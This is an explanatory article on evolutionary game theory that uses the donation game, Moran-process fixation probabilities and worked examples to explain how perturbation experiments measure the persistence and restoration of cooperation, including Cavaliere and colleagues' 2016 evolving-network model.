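# Perturbation experiments as a measure of the stability of cooperation and defection in evolutionary games

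## The game and the two uniform populations

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow strategies, earn payoffs from one another, and leave more copies of their strategy when they earn more. Much of the field concerns how cooperation can last when an individual that gives nothing can live off those that give. A perturbation experiment is one way to study this in a computer model. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) defines it as introducing an invader into a network where everyone else plays the opposite strategy, for example one cheater among cooperators. The experimenters run the model until the invader's strategy dies out or spreads to everyone, and repeat the trial many times. The invasion probability is the share of trials that end in a takeover. A low value means the original population is hard to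 overturn.

### The donation game

Cooperation here means paying a cost so that someone else has a benefit, as defined in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). When two individuals meet in the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A cheater, which much of the literature calls a defector, pays nothing and gives nothing but still collects whatever its partner gives. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, for example, cooperating cells make an adhesive and build a film that helps them all grow, while mutants that make none of the adhesive spread through the film and can make it collapse.

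The table gives the four possible payoffs and their values when b = 3 and c = 1. Cavaliere and colleagues used the same benefit-to-cost ratio in their 2016 experiments.

| Payoff to | when the partner is a cooperator | when the partner is a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| a cheater | b = 3 | 0 |

In either column the cheater earns exactly c more than the cooperator, so an individual gains by cheating whatever its partner does. Yet two cheaters get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each. This makes the donation game a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of conflict between individual and common interest. Hauert's *Evolutionary Dynamics* explains the name with the story of two burglars whom the police question separately. Each shortens his own sentence by blaming the other, whatever the other does. If both do so, they each serve three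 years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

The snowdrift game, which Hauert also treats, is a different kind of conflict over cooperation. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would rather shovel than stay stuck. The best choice is therefore the opposite of the partner's, and cooperators and cheaters can coexist indefinitely. The donation game rules this out by assuming that a cheater always does better than a cooperator in the same surroundings.

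Each individual in a population interacts with several neighbours, and its payoffs add up. A cooperator with m cooperating and n cheating neighbours earns m(b − c) − nc, and a cheater in its place earns mb. For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours and one cheating neighbour earns 7, and a cheater earns 12. The cheater always earns c more per neighbour, whichever strategies the neighbours play.

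### How payoff turns into copies

In evolutionary game theory, payoff affects evolution only through fitness, an individual's relative chance of passing on its strategy. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes a genetic and a cultural interpretation of this process, which share the same mathematics. In the genetic one, individuals inherit strategies through their genes, and successful types have more offspring. In the cultural one, people or firms imitate those who seem to be doing well, without deeper analysis.

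A common formula is f = 1 − δ + δP, where P is the payoff, f the fitness and δ the selection strength. At δ = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and payoff does not matter. At δ = 1 fitness equals payoff, which doesn't work for negative payoffs because a chance of reproducing can't be negative. In the example above, a lone cooperator among cheaters has an average payoff of −1, so its fitness is zero at δ = 0.5 and negative beyond that. An exponential formula avoids this problem because it gives a positive fitness for any payoff. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), whose network model the 2016 one is based on, sets fitness (there called "effective payoff") equal to (1 + δ) raised to the power of the payoff.

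With the cooperator at payoff 7 and the cheater at payoff 12, the exponential formula makes the cheater about 5 per cent more likely to be copied at δ = 0.01 and 61 per cent more likely at δ = 0.1. The effect of a given δ therefore depends on the formula and on how payoffs are combined. Under the linear formula, with payoffs averaged over partners, δ = 0.1 would have a much weaker effect.

What remains is the rule by which copies replace individuals. The simplest widely used one is the Moran process, which keeps the population at a constant size N. Each update step has two parts:

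1. A random draw picks one individual to copy, with chances proportional to fitness. Traulsen and Hauert compare it to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have wider fields.
2. A second draw, in which everyone has the same chance, picks one individual to remove. The new copy takes its place.

Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also describe the step as learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy, picks a teacher with probability proportional to fitness, and tries to imitate it.

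In this example, nine cooperators and one cheater all interact with one another (a "well-mixed" population). Payoffs are averaged over partners, and fitness follows the linear formula with δ = 0.1. The cheater meets only cooperators and averages 3, so its fitness is 1.2. Each cooperator meets eight cooperators and the cheater and averages 15/9, or about 1.67, so its fitness is about 1.07. The cheater therefore has an 11.1 per cent chance of being copied, compared with 10 per cent if payoff did not matter. For the number of cheaters to rise to two, the step must also remove a cooperator, and the chance of both is 10 per cent. The chance that the step copies a cooperator and removes the cheater is 8.9 per cent. In the remaining 81 per cent of cases, the numbers do not change.

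### Why a uniform population stays uniform

If all ten are cooperators, the first draw can only pick a cooperator to copy and the second can only pick a cooperator to remove, so the step leaves the population unchanged. The same is true of an all-cheater population. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, call these two states absorbing because a population that reaches either one stays there forever. A population with both strategies present keeps changing until it reaches one of them.

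Any of the ten cooperators would earn more by cheating, but copying can spread only strategies already in the population, and nobody cheats. The all-cooperator population would be just as permanent if cheating earned a hundred times as much. A uniform population never changes when left alone, whether or not it is stable, so testing its stability requires disturbing it.

This permanence depends on the model having no mutation and on individuals learning only by copying. If individuals occasionally switch strategy at random, the population can leave a uniform state by itself. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares the Moran process with rules under which individuals look at their own situation instead of copying others. Under one of these rules, introspection dynamics, an individual compares its present payoff with what it would have earned with the other strategy.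 A cooperator in an all-cooperator population could then start cheating without an example to copy, and cooperation could break down without an invader.

The 2016 experiments exclude both possibilities, since newcomers always take over the strategy of an existing individual and never mutate. In an evolving network, however, the links keep changing even when everyone plays the same strategy, so the experimenters ran the all-cooperator network until its structure had roughly settled before adding the cheater.

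### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Biologists had a test for resistance to invaders long before these simulations. John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in a 1972 chapter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, and it became central to *The logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), which he wrote with George Price. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death, though a more ruthless animal would seem to win more. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which is roughly a strategy such that, if most of a population plays it, no mutant strategy would do better.

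Their exact definition compares a resident strategy I with every alternative J. Write E(X, Y) for the expected payoff to an individual playing X against one playing Y. Then I is an ESS if, for every J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that against residents, residents do better than the mutant;
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the two do equally well against residents, but residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

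The first condition matters most because a rare mutant meets almost nobody but residents. Maynard Smith and Price illustrated the test by simulating fights between five types of animal. In a population of Hawks, which always fight dangerously, a Hawk had an average payoff of −19.5, while a Mouse, which retreats as soon as its opponent turns dangerous, averaged 19.5. Hawk is therefore not an ESS. The second condition applies when a mutant does exactly as well as the residents. Maynard Smith and Price argued that such a mutant can become more common by chance until mutants start to meet one another, and then how they do against each other matters too.

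In the donation game, the first condition is enough to decide both cases. In an all-cheater population, a resident earns 0 and a lone cooperator earns −c, so cheating is an ESS. In an all-cooperator population, a resident earns b − c and a lone cheater earns b, so cooperation is not an ESS for any positive c, however large the benefit. For example, with b = 300 and c = 1, two cooperators would earn 299 each, but the cheater would earn 300.

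One can also follow what happens after the invasion has begun. The replicator equation, the usual description of a very large well-mixed population, makes a strategy's share grow when its payoff is above average and shrink when it is below. If x is the share of cooperators, they earn xb − c on average and cheaters earn xb. The equation then becomes

dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x),

which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. The benefit b has dropped out altogether. Hauert ran this case as an online simulation, which he describes in Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*: starting from 99 per cent cooperators, the population still ends with none. The average payoff is x(b − c), so in the numerical example it slides from almost 2 to 0 on the way, although at every moment selection is favouring the individuals that earn more. Selection strength does not alter the verdict either. Nowak, Sasaki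 and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, note that it cancels out of the replicator equation.

The result is clear, but it applies only to the one-shot game in an unstructured population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. It may not hold when cooperators meet mostly other cooperators or can withhold help from known cheaters.

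### What chance changes in a finite population

The replicator equation is deterministic, so a strategy with higher payoff always spreads and one with lower payoff always vanishes. In a finite population, chance also matters, most of all for a single invader, because one unlucky draw can eliminate its strategy.

The cheater among nine cooperators has the advantage, but the next time the number of cheaters changes, it rises to two in only about 53 per cent of cases. In the other 47 per cent, the cheater dies out. When one cooperator invades nine cheaters, the first change is an increase to two cooperators in 46 per cent of cases. By the formula that Taylor and colleagues give, the cheater eventually takes over the population of ten in only about 17 per cent of trials, and the cooperator in about 5 per cent. An invader that is neither better nor worse than the residents takes over with probability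 1/N, here 10 per cent, since all N individuals are equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population.

In a large population, the replicator equation is right about shares but not about single individuals. A lone mutant's first few draws are as risky there as in a small population. In the simplest case, where the mutant's fitness is always 1.1 times that of the residents, Hauert's solution of the Moran process gives a takeover probability of about 15 per cent for N = 10 and about 9 per cent for N = 100, and it stays near 9 per cent however large the population grows. Population geneticists have known this for a century. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* describes a rule of thumb that a mutant with a small advantage s takes over a large population with a probability of about 2s in the classic model where each generation replaces the last all at once. A mutant with a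 1 per cent advantage therefore fails about 98 times in 100. Much of the loss happens at the start. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance that a slightly advantaged mutant leaves no copies in the first generation at about 37 per cent, provided its arrival barely changes the size of the population.

In a finite population, resistance to an invader varies by degree, but the ESS test is only pass or fail. All-cooperator fails whether a lone cheater would overturn it in 17 trials out of 100 or in 90, and all-cheater passes although a lone cooperator sometimes invades successfully. The invasion probability measures how resistant a population is, and its value under chance alone is 1/N.

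## The invasion probability and how to calculate it

Each trial in a perturbation experiment has four steps:

1. Prepare a population in which everyone plays the same strategy.
2. Put in one individual that plays the opposite strategy.
3. Run update steps until only one strategy is left.
4. Write down 1 if the surviving strategy is the invader's and 0 if it is the residents'.

The next trial begins with a fresh uniform population. The average score over all trials estimates the invasion probability, ψ. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, treat each trial as the toss of a biased coin, with ψ as the unknown bias. More trials generally bring the estimate closer to the true value. Cavaliere and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for every setting of their model.

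In a well-mixed population the first step takes no work, because "100 cooperators" describes the population completely. In an evolving network, the links also need time to settle before the invasion. Cavaliere and colleagues (2016) allowed 1,000 update steps for this, and *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings* describes a similar experiment with 10,000. The experiments also differ in how the invader arrives. In the 2016 experiment a newcomer joins the network as a cheater, while in the other a randomly chosen member switches to cheating. This makes no real difference where everyone meets everyone, but in a network it can affect which neighbours the invader starts with.

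The score depends only on how the trial ends. If cheaters climb to 90 out of 100 and then die out, the trial counts as 0, just as it does when the initial cheater disappears at once. The length of the trial doesn't affect the score.

### Persistence and restoration

The invasion probability ψ has two values to measure, one for each kind of invader and the population it enters. When a cheater enters a population of cooperators, ψ is the probability that cooperation collapses, and Cavaliere and colleagues call 1 − ψ the persistence of cooperation. When a cooperator enters a population of cheaters, ψ is the probability that cooperation returns, which they call restoration.

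Persistence and restoration are measured in separate sets of trials because they start from different populations. Persistence trials start with 99 cooperators and one cheater, while restoration trials start with one cooperator and 99 cheaters. So if cooperation persists in 90 per cent of trials, a lone cooperator doesn't necessarily restore it in 10 per cent.

### Deriving the exact value

In a well-mixed population, a short calculation gives ψ exactly, without simulation. The calculation works because only the number of invaders can change, and it changes by at most one in each update step. The derivation below follows Traulsen and Hauert.

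Suppose k of the N individuals currently play the invader's strategy, and let φ(k) be the chance that this strategy eventually takes over. Two values are known from the start: φ(0) = 0, because an extinct strategy can't return, and φ(N) = 1. In the next update step, k rises by one with some chance u(k), falls by one with some chance d(k), and otherwise stays where it is. The chance of an eventual takeover now must equal the average of the chances after the step, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

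φ(k) = u(k) · φ(k+1) + d(k) · φ(k−1) + [1 − u(k) − d(k)] · φ(k)

The φ(k) on the left cancels against the φ(k) on the right, and what remains rearranges to

φ(k+1) − φ(k) = γ(k) · [φ(k) − φ(k−1)], where γ(k) = d(k)/u(k).

The probability of a takeover rises from 0 to 1 in N steps, one for each added invader. The equation gives each increase as the previous one multiplied by γ, the chance of losing an invader divided by the chance of gaining one. Since the increases must add up to 1, this determines all of them.

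For example, take a population of four in which the number of invaders is always twice as likely to rise as to fall, so that γ = 1/2. If the first step has height h, the others have heights h/2, h/4 and h/8. The heights must add up to 1, so 15h/8 = 1 and h = 8/15. A single invader therefore takes over with probability 8/15, or about 53 per cent. Two invaders take over with probability 12/15, and three with probability 14/15.

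The same argument for any population gives the general formula:

φ(k) = [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k−1)] / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N−1)]

The numerator adds up the first k steps and the denominator adds up all N, in units of the first step. For a single invader the numerator is just 1, so

ψ = φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N−1)].

In the Moran process, any step that raises or lowers the number of invaders has to pick one invader and one resident, so the numbers of invaders and residents cancel out of the ratio γ(k). This leaves the fitness of a resident divided by the fitness of an invader when there are k invaders.

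If γ is the same for every k, the sums are geometric series and the formula shrinks to

φ(k) = (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γᴺ).

This happens when the invader has a fixed relative fitness. It also happens in the donation game with exponential fitness, because the payoff difference between a cheater and a cooperator doesn't depend on how many of each there are. In *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) note that a cooperator in this game is equivalent to a mutant with a fixed disadvantage. With linear fitness the equivalence is only approximate. In the ten-member population of the previous section, γ for the cheaters falls from 0.889 when there is one cheater to 0.857 when there are nine.

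The last step of the staircase, 1 − φ(N−1), is the probability of the opposite invasion. It is the chance that N − 1 invaders fail to take over, which is the same event as the one remaining resident taking back the whole population. So if the staircase describes cheaters invading, its first step is the cheater's invasion probability and its last step is the cooperator's. Traulsen and Hauert show that the ratio of the last step to the first is the product of all the γ's in between.

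The formula depends on the copying rule only through the ratio γ, so different rules with the same γ give the same ψ. In the pairwise comparison process, for example, one of two randomly chosen individuals adopts the other's strategy with a probability that rises with the payoff difference. With the commonly used S-shaped curve for that probability, γ and therefore ψ are exactly the same as in the Moran process with exponential fitness, although the two processes can take very different times to finish.

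### The neutral benchmark

If payoff doesn't matter, a rise and a fall are equally likely at every k, so γ = 1. All N steps of the staircase have the same height, so a single invader takes over with probability 1/N, as before, and k invaders with probability k/N. Traulsen and Hauert point out that this result requires only equal chances of moving up and down at each k, so the population can change quickly at some values of k and slowly at others.

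Nowak and colleagues compare ψ with 1/N, the probability of a takeover by chance alone, and often work with the ratio of the two, N·ψ. Selection favours the invader replacing the residents if ψ is above 1/N and opposes it if ψ is below.

An invasion probability is hard to interpret without this benchmark. Suppose that a cheater takes over in 1.59 per cent of trials. In a population of 10, a neutral invader, which has no advantage or disadvantage, takes over in 10 per cent of trials, so the cheater is about a sixth as successful. In a population of 100 the cheater is 1.59 times as successful as a neutral invader, and in a population of 10,000 it is 159 times as successful. The same figure can therefore be evidence of strong resistance to cheaters or of very little, depending on the population size.

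Persistence is especially easy to misread because it is high even when cheating brings no gain. In a population of 100, cooperation would survive a lone cheater 99 per cent of the time by chance alone. A cheater that succeeds in 1.59 per cent of trials therefore does better than chance, even though cooperation survives in the other 98.41 per cent. Restoration can be misread in the opposite way, because its probability is low even under chance alone. In this population, a restoration probability of 0.5 per cent is half of what chance would give.

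In the donation game, the two invasion probabilities also constrain each other. When cheaters invade, γ is below 1, so each step of their staircase is lower than the one before. The steps average 1/N, so the first, which is the cheater's invasion probability, must be higher than 1/N, and the last, which is the cooperator's, must be lower. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, note that this holds for every game in which switching strategy changes an individual's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, provided the population is unstructured or selection is weak. Outside these conditions, both invasion probabilities can be above 1/N, as can happen in the snowdrift game, or both can be below it, as in games where each strategy does best against itself.

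Maciejewski and colleagues define the benchmark more generally than 1/N, as the chance that one particular resident of the uniform population becomes the ancestor of everyone. In a well-mixed population this chance is always 1/N. It can differ from 1/N when some individuals have more partners than others, payoffs add up over partners, and the invaders tend to arise in particular places.

### A worked example

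In this example, 100 individuals all interact with one another, with b = 3 and c = 1. Fitness is (1 + δ) raised to the power of the payoff, with δ = 0.01, and each individual's payoff is the average over its 99 partners.

The calculation starts with how much more a cheater earns than a cooperator. Suppose there are i cooperators. A cheater meets all i of them, but a cooperator meets only i − 1, since nobody is their own partner. The cooperator also pays c to everyone it meets. The cheater's average payoff is therefore higher by

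c + b/(N − 1) = 1 + 3/99 ≈ 1.0303.

The number of cooperators i cancels out, so a cheater's fitness is always 1.01 to the power of 1.0303, or about 1.0103, times that of a cooperator. At any point in the trial, the next change in numbers therefore has a 50.3 per cent chance of favouring the cheaters.

For one cheater among 99 cooperators, γ is 1/1.0103, or 0.9898, and

ψ = (1 − 0.9898) / (1 − 0.9898¹⁰⁰) = 0.0102 / 0.6413 ≈ 0.0159.

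For one cooperator among 99 cheaters, γ is 1.0103, and

ψ = (1.0103 − 1) / (1.0103¹⁰⁰ − 1) = 0.0103 / 1.788 ≈ 0.0058.

The neutral value is 0.01, so the cheater succeeds about 1.6 times as often as a neutral invader would, and the cooperator a little over half as often. A fitness difference of 1 per cent has this large an effect because it applies every time the number of invaders changes. But the invader would still die out in nearly every trial, whichever strategy it plays.

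According to the formula for k invaders, five cooperators entering together take over with probability 0.029, and ten do so with probability 0.060. These are about five and ten times the probability for a single cooperator, but still well below the neutral values of 0.05 and 0.10. Even when the population starts with 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, the cooperators take over only 37 per cent of the time.

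Because of the term b/(N − 1), cooperation does worse in this population when it produces larger benefits. Raising b from 3 to 300 increases the cheater's lead from 1.03 to 4.03 and lowers the cooperator's chance of taking over from 0.0058 to about 0.0008. Cooperators give to everyone except themselves, so on average a larger benefit raises the payoffs of an individual's competitors more than its own. In a very large population the term vanishes and b makes no difference, as in the replicator equation. Nowak and colleagues describe a related effect for reciprocal strategies in repeated games, where helping a competitor is a significant disadvantage if the population is very small.

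### The same game with summed payoffs

Now change only one thing and let each individual's payoff be the sum over its 99 partners instead of the average. The cheater's lead becomes 99 times as large:

(N − 1)c + b = 99 + 3 = 102.

The ratio of a cheater's fitness to a cooperator's is now 1.01 to the power of 102, or about 2.76. The next change in numbers increases the number of cheaters 73 per cent of the time.

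| | Averaged payoffs | Summed payoffs | Payoff ignored (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheater's lead in payoff | 1.03 | 102 | no effect |
| Cheater's fitness ÷ cooperator's fitness | 1.0103 | 2.76 | 1 |
| One cheater takes over | 0.0159 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Cooperation persists after one cheater | 0.984 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| One cooperator takes over (restoration) | 0.0058 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.01 |

With summed payoffs, the cheater takes over in 64 per cent of trials. In almost all of the others, the cheaters die out early by chance. Once there are five cheaters, their chance of taking over is 99.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent when payoffs are averaged. The cooperator's chance of taking over is about 10⁻⁴⁴, too small to observe in any feasible number of trials.

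The two cases have the same b, c, δ, population size and payoff from every meeting. They differ only in how the modeller converts the payoffs from 99 meetings into one number. Yet cooperation survives a cheater 98 times out of 100 in one case and usually collapses in the other, so someone who saw only the invasion probabilities would probably conclude that these were two very different games.

Maciejewski and colleagues explain why the change is so large. When everyone has the same number of partners, summing payoffs instead of averaging them is equivalent to multiplying the selection strength by the number of interactions. This equivalence is exact for their formula, e^(δ × payoff). In the (1 + δ) version used here, summed payoffs with δ = 0.01 give the same results as averaged payoffs with δ = 1.68, because 1.01⁹⁹ is 2.68. Summed payoffs would give the probabilities of 0.0159 and 0.0058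 only if δ were about 0.0001.

Comparing values of δ between papers is risky because some papers average payoffs over partners and others sum them. Nowak and colleagues, Traulsen and Hauert, and Hindersin and colleagues all average them. Traulsen and colleagues sum them in their 2007 model. Cavaliere and colleagues sum them over an individual's neighbours in the network, as does *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations*, which uses the same kind of evolving network and the same fitness formula. A δ of 0.01 may therefore mean almost neutral evolution in one paper and strong selection in another. In a well-mixed population with summed payoffs, the strength of selection at a given δ also depends on population size, since every additional member is one more partner.

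Under both rules, the cheater's invasion probability is above the 0.01 benchmark and the cooperator's is below it, and this would hold for any positive δ. So for this game in a well-mixed population, the game determines the direction of the effect, but the size depends heavily on modelling choices that have little to do with cooperation.

Even the direction of the effect is less certain when some individuals have many more partners than others. Summing payoffs then gives well-connected individuals more influence, so it does more than change the strength of selection. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, simulated networks in which a few members have very many links, starting with only cheaters and letting cooperators appear by mutation. Cooperation did much better with summed payoffs than with averaged ones, the opposite of what happens to the lone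 cooperator in the example above.

### Approximations and the limits of the formula

Many papers replace the exact formula with an approximation for weak selection, because it is much easier to interpret. For the donation game, the version in Traulsen and colleagues amounts to

ψ ≈ (1/N) · [1 + s(N − 1)/2],

where s is the natural logarithm of the invader's fitness divided by the residents'. It shows at a glance that the invader beats 1/N exactly when it is fitter. With averaged payoffs, s is about 0.0103 for the cheater and −0.0103 for the cooperator, and the approximation gives 0.0151 and 0.0049. These are in the right region but too low, by 5 per cent for the cheater and 15 per cent for the cooperator. With summed payoffs, s is about 1.01 for the cheater and −1.01 for the cooperator, and the approximation gives the cooperator a takeover probability of −0.49, which is meaningless.

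A rule of thumb from Hindersin and colleagues explains the failure. Selection counts as weak only if selection strength multiplied by population size is far below 1, and as strong if this product is far above 1. Here the product, in terms of s, is about 1 with averaged payoffs and about 100 with summed payoffs. The product indicates whether the approximation is safe, which the selection strength of 0.01 alone does not.

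The exact formula applies only when there are two strategies and the number of invaders changes by at most one at a time. In the Wright–Fisher process, a whole generation is replaced at once, so the number can jump from 1 to 7, for example, and the formula no longer applies. Hindersin and colleagues show that the invasion probability can still be found by solving a system of equations, one for each possible number of invaders, but this takes more computing. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two strategies, but only as an approximation when the strategies have nearly equal fitness.

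The invasion probability is harder to calculate on a network because it depends on the invaders' positions as well as their number. Two neighbouring cheaters have a different chance of invading than two cheaters at opposite ends of the network. A fixed network of N individuals can have up to 2ᴺ arrangements of the two strategies, each needing its own equation. For N = 100 that is about 10³⁰ equations, far too many to solve directly. Symmetry can reduce the number for some regular networks, but not for irregular ones.

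Sometimes there is no formula for the payoffs. In *Discrete Event Population Updates*, Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026) consider students looking for a free seat in a library with several floors. Some start at the top and others at the bottom, and how long the search takes depends on what everyone else does. The only practical way to find a strategy's payoff is to simulate the queues.

In such cases the experimenter has to go back to running trials and counting. The exact formula is still useful for checking the program. Hindersin and colleagues simulated well-mixed populations, for which they could calculate the exact probability, and measured the error in their estimates. They also recommend skipping the update steps that leave the numbers unchanged, which make up about 98 per cent of steps when there is one invader among 100. The program does this by drawing the length of each idle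 stretch at random. When the numbers do change, the probability that the invaders gain is an invader's fitness divided by the sum of an invader's and a resident's fitness, which gives the figures of 50.3 and 73 per cent.

Cavaliere and colleagues estimated persistence and restoration entirely from trials. Even the 2ᴺ equations would not be enough for their evolving networks, because the state of the population includes the changing links as well as who is a cheater.

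## One cheater among cooperators, one cooperator among cheaters

Cavaliere and colleagues ran their 2016 experiments because they suspected that cooperation might collapse suddenly even when conditions changed gradually. They also looked for warning signs, such as cheaters taking longer to die out, but they first needed to know at what point the collapse happens.

### How the network evolves

The model comes from their 2011 paper. It has 100 individuals, each a cooperator or a cheater, who play the donation game with all their neighbours. An update step goes as follows:

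1. The program calculates each individual's fitness from its summed payoffs, using the exponential formula.
2. A random draw picks a role-model from the whole network, with chances proportional to fitness.
3. A newcomer joins and adopts the role-model's strategy. It links to the role-model with probability p and to each of the role-model's neighbours with probability q.
4. Another draw, in which every existing individual has the same chance, removes one individual and all its links.

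The probabilities p and q are the embedding parameters. If p = 0.6, q = 0.8 and the role-model has ten neighbours, the newcomer starts with 8.6 links on average and has an 11 per cent chance of linking to all ten neighbours. Cavaliere and colleagues introduced the model with two kinds of copying in mind. People who join a social network imitate successful members and get to know their friends, and a dividing cell passes on both its genes and its physical contacts.

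Individuals play only with their neighbours, but a newcomer can copy anyone in the network. A cheater therefore competes with cooperators it never meets. Individuals never change their strategy or look for new partners. They gain links when newcomers connect to them and lose links when neighbours disappear.

The parameter q largely determines how dense the network becomes. If individuals have k links on average and payoff plays no role, a newcomer adds p + qk links on average, and the individual that leaves removes about k. Gains and losses balance when k is about p/(1 − q). For a population of 100 with p = 0.6, a more exact calculation gives an average of 1.2 links per individual at q = 0.5, 2.9 at q = 0.8, 5.4 at q = 0.9, 10 at q = 0.95 and 59 at q = 1. Most of the increase in density comes as q rises from 0.9 to 1.

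### The design of the experiment

Cavaliere and colleagues fixed p at 0.6 and b/c at 3, and increased q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. They ran 20,000 trials at each value of q, and in each trial a cheater joined as a newcomer after the 1,000 settling steps. *Learning in Adaptive Networks* (Yang 2016), a doctoral thesis by the article's second author, describes the same experiment in more detail and plots the results for δ = 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With 51 values of q, the four persistence curves alone required about four million trials.

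An individual stays in the network for 100 steps on average, so almost nobody from the starting population is left after 1,000. The number of links can take longer to settle. Without selection, the share of the initial gap between the average number of links and its final value that remains after 1,000 steps is about 2 per cent at q = 0.8, 11 per cent at q = 0.9 and 55 per cent at q = 0.98. If the networks started out sparse, as they did in the 2011 simulations, those with q near 1 were probably still gaining links when the cheater arrived. The paper describes the structure only as "quasi-stable".

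A more serious omission is that the article's main text gives the ratio b/c but not b or c. The ratio is enough to determine the direction of selection but not its strength, because payoffs here are summed over neighbours and then used as an exponent. Multiplying both b and c by ten therefore has almost the same effect as multiplying a small δ by ten.

In the extreme case p = q = 1, persistence varies widely even with b/c fixed at 3. Everyone ends up linked to everyone else, so the model becomes the well-mixed population with summed payoffs from the worked example. With δ = 0.01, persistence there was 36 per cent for b = 3 and c = 1. It would be 90 per cent for b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and practically zero for b = 30 and c = 10. The curves for different values of δ can still be compared with each other if b and c were the same throughout. The numerical examples below assume b = 3 and c = 1.

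### Persistence: a long plateau and a steep fall

Almost every cheater died out over a wide range of q, but persistence fell steeply above a certain value. The fall began at a lower q under stronger selection, and at high δ a single cheater was almost certain to take over once q was large enough.

For δ = 0.01, Yang's thesis places the collapse somewhere between q = 0.75 and q = 1, where the network also becomes much denser. Yang recorded the largest number of cheaters in each trial for several values of q. At q = 0.75, the cheaters usually died out while there were still few of them. As q rose towards 1, more trials reached the maximum of 100 cheaters, until most did.

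Cavaliere and colleagues describe the loss of cooperation as abrupt and nonlinear but continuous. The experiment showed that it is abrupt, since a small increase in q can make a large difference to persistence. The continuity follows from the model itself. In a finite population, every probability in an update step changes smoothly with q, so the probability that the cheaters eventually win must also change smoothly.

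A critical transition is an abrupt change from one stable state to another when conditions cross a threshold. The preprint of February 2016 argued that the collapse "resembles a critical transition". The article published that August said only that it "may resemble features" of one, and added that the model was hard to analyse mathematically. The later wording fits the evidence better, since a steep curve alone doesn't show that there are two stable states with a threshold between them.

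### The small peak under weak selection

Under weak selection, persistence rises slightly as q increases, peaks at an intermediate q, and then collapses. Under strong selection, it falls throughout.

The rise is so small that part of the graph had to be enlarged to show it. In Yang's version, the vertical axis of the enlargement runs from 0.98 to 1, with the neutral value, 0.99, in the middle. According to Yang, when selection is weak, the cheater's fate at low q is a matter of chance because the network has few links and everyone earns about the same. Persistence there is therefore about 0.99, and the peak lies above it.

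So the plateau is less impressive than it looks on the full graph. Cavaliere and colleagues call cooperation "uninvadable" in this range, but only the part of the curve above 0.99 is evidence that the network protects cooperation. That band is narrow, but a persistence of 0.998, for example, would mean that a cheater succeeds only a fifth as often as a neutral invader.

Cooperation was also most stable at an intermediate q in the 2011 simulations, which suggests that this protection is real. These simulations used δ = 0.01 and let newcomers occasionally mutate, so the population could switch between all-cooperator and all-cheater states by itself. At q = 0.6, these switches were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75, and the population consisted mostly of cooperators.

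### Why cooperators build the networks that cheaters exploit

In a network of cooperators, each link gives both individuals a payoff of b − c = 2. An individual with 20 links therefore earns 40, and one with five links earns 10. At δ = 0.01, the first is about 35 per cent more likely to be chosen as a role-model. Newcomers therefore tend to copy well-connected individuals and inherit many of their links. Removal does not depend on payoff, so the individuals removed have, on average, an average number of links. Because newcomers arrive better connected than average, the network becomes denser than it would without selection.

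The links that raise cooperators' payoffs also increase the advantage of cheating. A cheater's payoff is c higher per link than that of a cooperator with the same neighbours, so with k links its fitness is (1 + δ)^(ck) times the cooperator's. The table gives this ratio for c = 1.

| Links | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
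| 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 4.32 | 17.4 |

With three links, a cheater at δ = 0.01 is 3 per cent more likely to be copied than a cooperator in its place. With 30 links, it is 35 per cent more likely at δ = 0.01 and more than 17 times as likely at δ = 0.1. When selection is stronger (larger δ), a cheater needs fewer links to have the same advantage, which helps explain why the collapse comes at a lower q.

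Cavaliere and colleagues (2011) describe how a newly arrived cheater invades. The cheater earns a higher payoff and lowers the payoffs of the cooperators around it, and both effects make the next newcomer more likely to copy it. The copy links to many of the same cooperators, so the invasion starts quickly.

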